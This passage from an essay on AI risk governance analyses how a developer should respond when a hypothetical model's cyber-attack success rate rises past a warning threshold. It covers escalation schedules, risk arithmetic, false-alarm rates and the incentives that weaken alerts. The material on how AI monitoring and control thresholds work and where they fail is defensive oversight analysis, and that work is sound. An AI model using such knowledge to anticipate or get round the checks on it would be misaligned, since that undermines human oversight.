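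Both cases also show why a dashboard should include how long a failure went undiscovered. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家, but in July it took a week to learn about the attack. In a separate incident, Anthropic cut off contractors' unauthorised access to its models within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access had been open for several weeks. Measuring response time from the first alert would make both companies look much faster than they were.

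### What happens when Larch scores 41%

Two months into Larch's approval, a second team gives it better software for managing long tasks. Without any retraining, Larch now succeeds on 164 of 400 attempts at the same 40 break-ins, or 41%.

The score is above 35%, which meets the trigger for better elicitation. With the same within-task correlation as before, the 95% interval is about 30–52%. The top of the interval is now above 50%, the score at which the developer thinks danger begins.

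Random variation between runs is a poor explanation for the 11-point rise. It gives the difference between the scores a standard error of only about 2.4 points, less than a quarter of the rise. Easier tasks can't explain the rise either, because both teams used the same ones. But if the second team tuned its software on these 40 tasks, its score will be too high, and the developer would need new tasks to find out by how much.

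| When | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | Tester | Tells the head of cyber testing, who checks the logs |
| Next day | Head of cyber testing | Freezes new products and tool connections, and tells the safety advisers, product managers and chief executive |
| Within three days | Chief executive | Chooses temporary restrictions and informs the board |
| Within two weeks | Security experts | Repeat the realistic attack with the new software |
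| After that | Chief executive | Makes a new decision with a new expiry date |

The developer should also tell its customers, because a hospital that approved Larch partly on the basis of the published 30% has its own decision to reopen. Neither Anthropic's schedule nor the OpenAI commitments that Blockport describes would clearly require an early public update, because Larch has not changed and is already on sale.

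The old risk estimate no longer holds. Among 1,000 models like Larch, the developer had expected 80 dangerous and 90 harmless ones to score at least 35%. If the experts' failed attempt is still good evidence, it would narrow these to 8 dangerous models and 81 harmless ones. Larch's chance of being dangerous is then 8/89, or about 9%, which gives a yearly risk of 9 in 10,000 without restrictions. A filter that removes two thirds of the risk would lower this to 3 in 10,000, three times the developer's limit.

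The experts used the old software, so their failure may no longer be good evidence. Without that evidence, the chance that Larch is dangerous is 47%, and even with the filter the yearly risk is about 16 in 10,000.

These figures may be too high, because the developer worked out the test's error rates using models with older tools. The developer could check by giving the new tools to Larch's predecessor, which scored 22%. If that model also gained 11 points, and there was good evidence that it was harmless, then harmless models would reach the 35% warning level more often, and a score above that level would be a weaker sign of danger. But this wouldn't justify raising the warning level by 11 points, since criminals can use better tools too.

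The chief executive can again choose between full release, restrictions and withdrawal. To keep Larch in all three products, the developer would need a filter that removes 89% of the risk on the lower estimate or 98% on the higher one. The developer could also turn off Larch's coding tools, allow only vetted customers to use them, or withdraw Larch. Limiting Larch to vetted customers until the experts finish seems the best temporary choice, because it protects most of the people at risk and the developer can reverse it in two weeks. If the developer had published Larch's weights, it would have had few useful options beyond warning hospitals.

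### The cost of reopening too often

A developer that retests often will get false alarms. Suppose Larch's true success rate were still 30% and testers drew 40 new break-ins every month. Each test would have about an 18% chance of reaching 35% by luck, and the developer would have about a 90% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

Rerunning the same 40 tasks gives far fewer false alarms than using new ones. If Larch's true rate on those tasks were 30%, the measured rate would reach 35% by chance only about once in 1,000 tests. The original tasks are therefore better for detecting a change, and new ones are better for checking whether the change carries over to other networks.

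The developer could also require a second test on new tasks before it acts. Two lucky results in a row would happen only about 3% of the time, but a model with a true rate of 38% would reach the warning level in both tests only about half the time. A sensible compromise is to apply less disruptive restrictions after the first result and save more disruptive ones, such as withdrawal, until after the second.

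When a highest-priority alert goes off inside OpenAI's research systems, staff should pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They don't have to prove that there is a danger before pausing, which avoids the mistake NASA made with Challenger. The rule works well for a single training job because stopping one for an hour does little harm, but it would be less suitable for a public product, where a false alarm could interrupt thousands of customers.

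Frequent false alarms also change how people behave. After a hundred in a row, staff will probably look less carefully at the next alert. If every higher score freezes three products, product managers have a reason to discourage better tests, and testers may stop looking for better tools. An expiry date helps because the developer has to run the tests anyway and no single tester is responsible for reopening the decision.

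After a few false alarms, someone will also suggest raising the warning level. That may be justified, but thezvi wants companies to honour their thresholds even when a crossing seems harmless, and to accept some drawbacks. The developer could record false alarms and use them to set the warning level at each scheduled renewal, but never while an alarm is unresolved.
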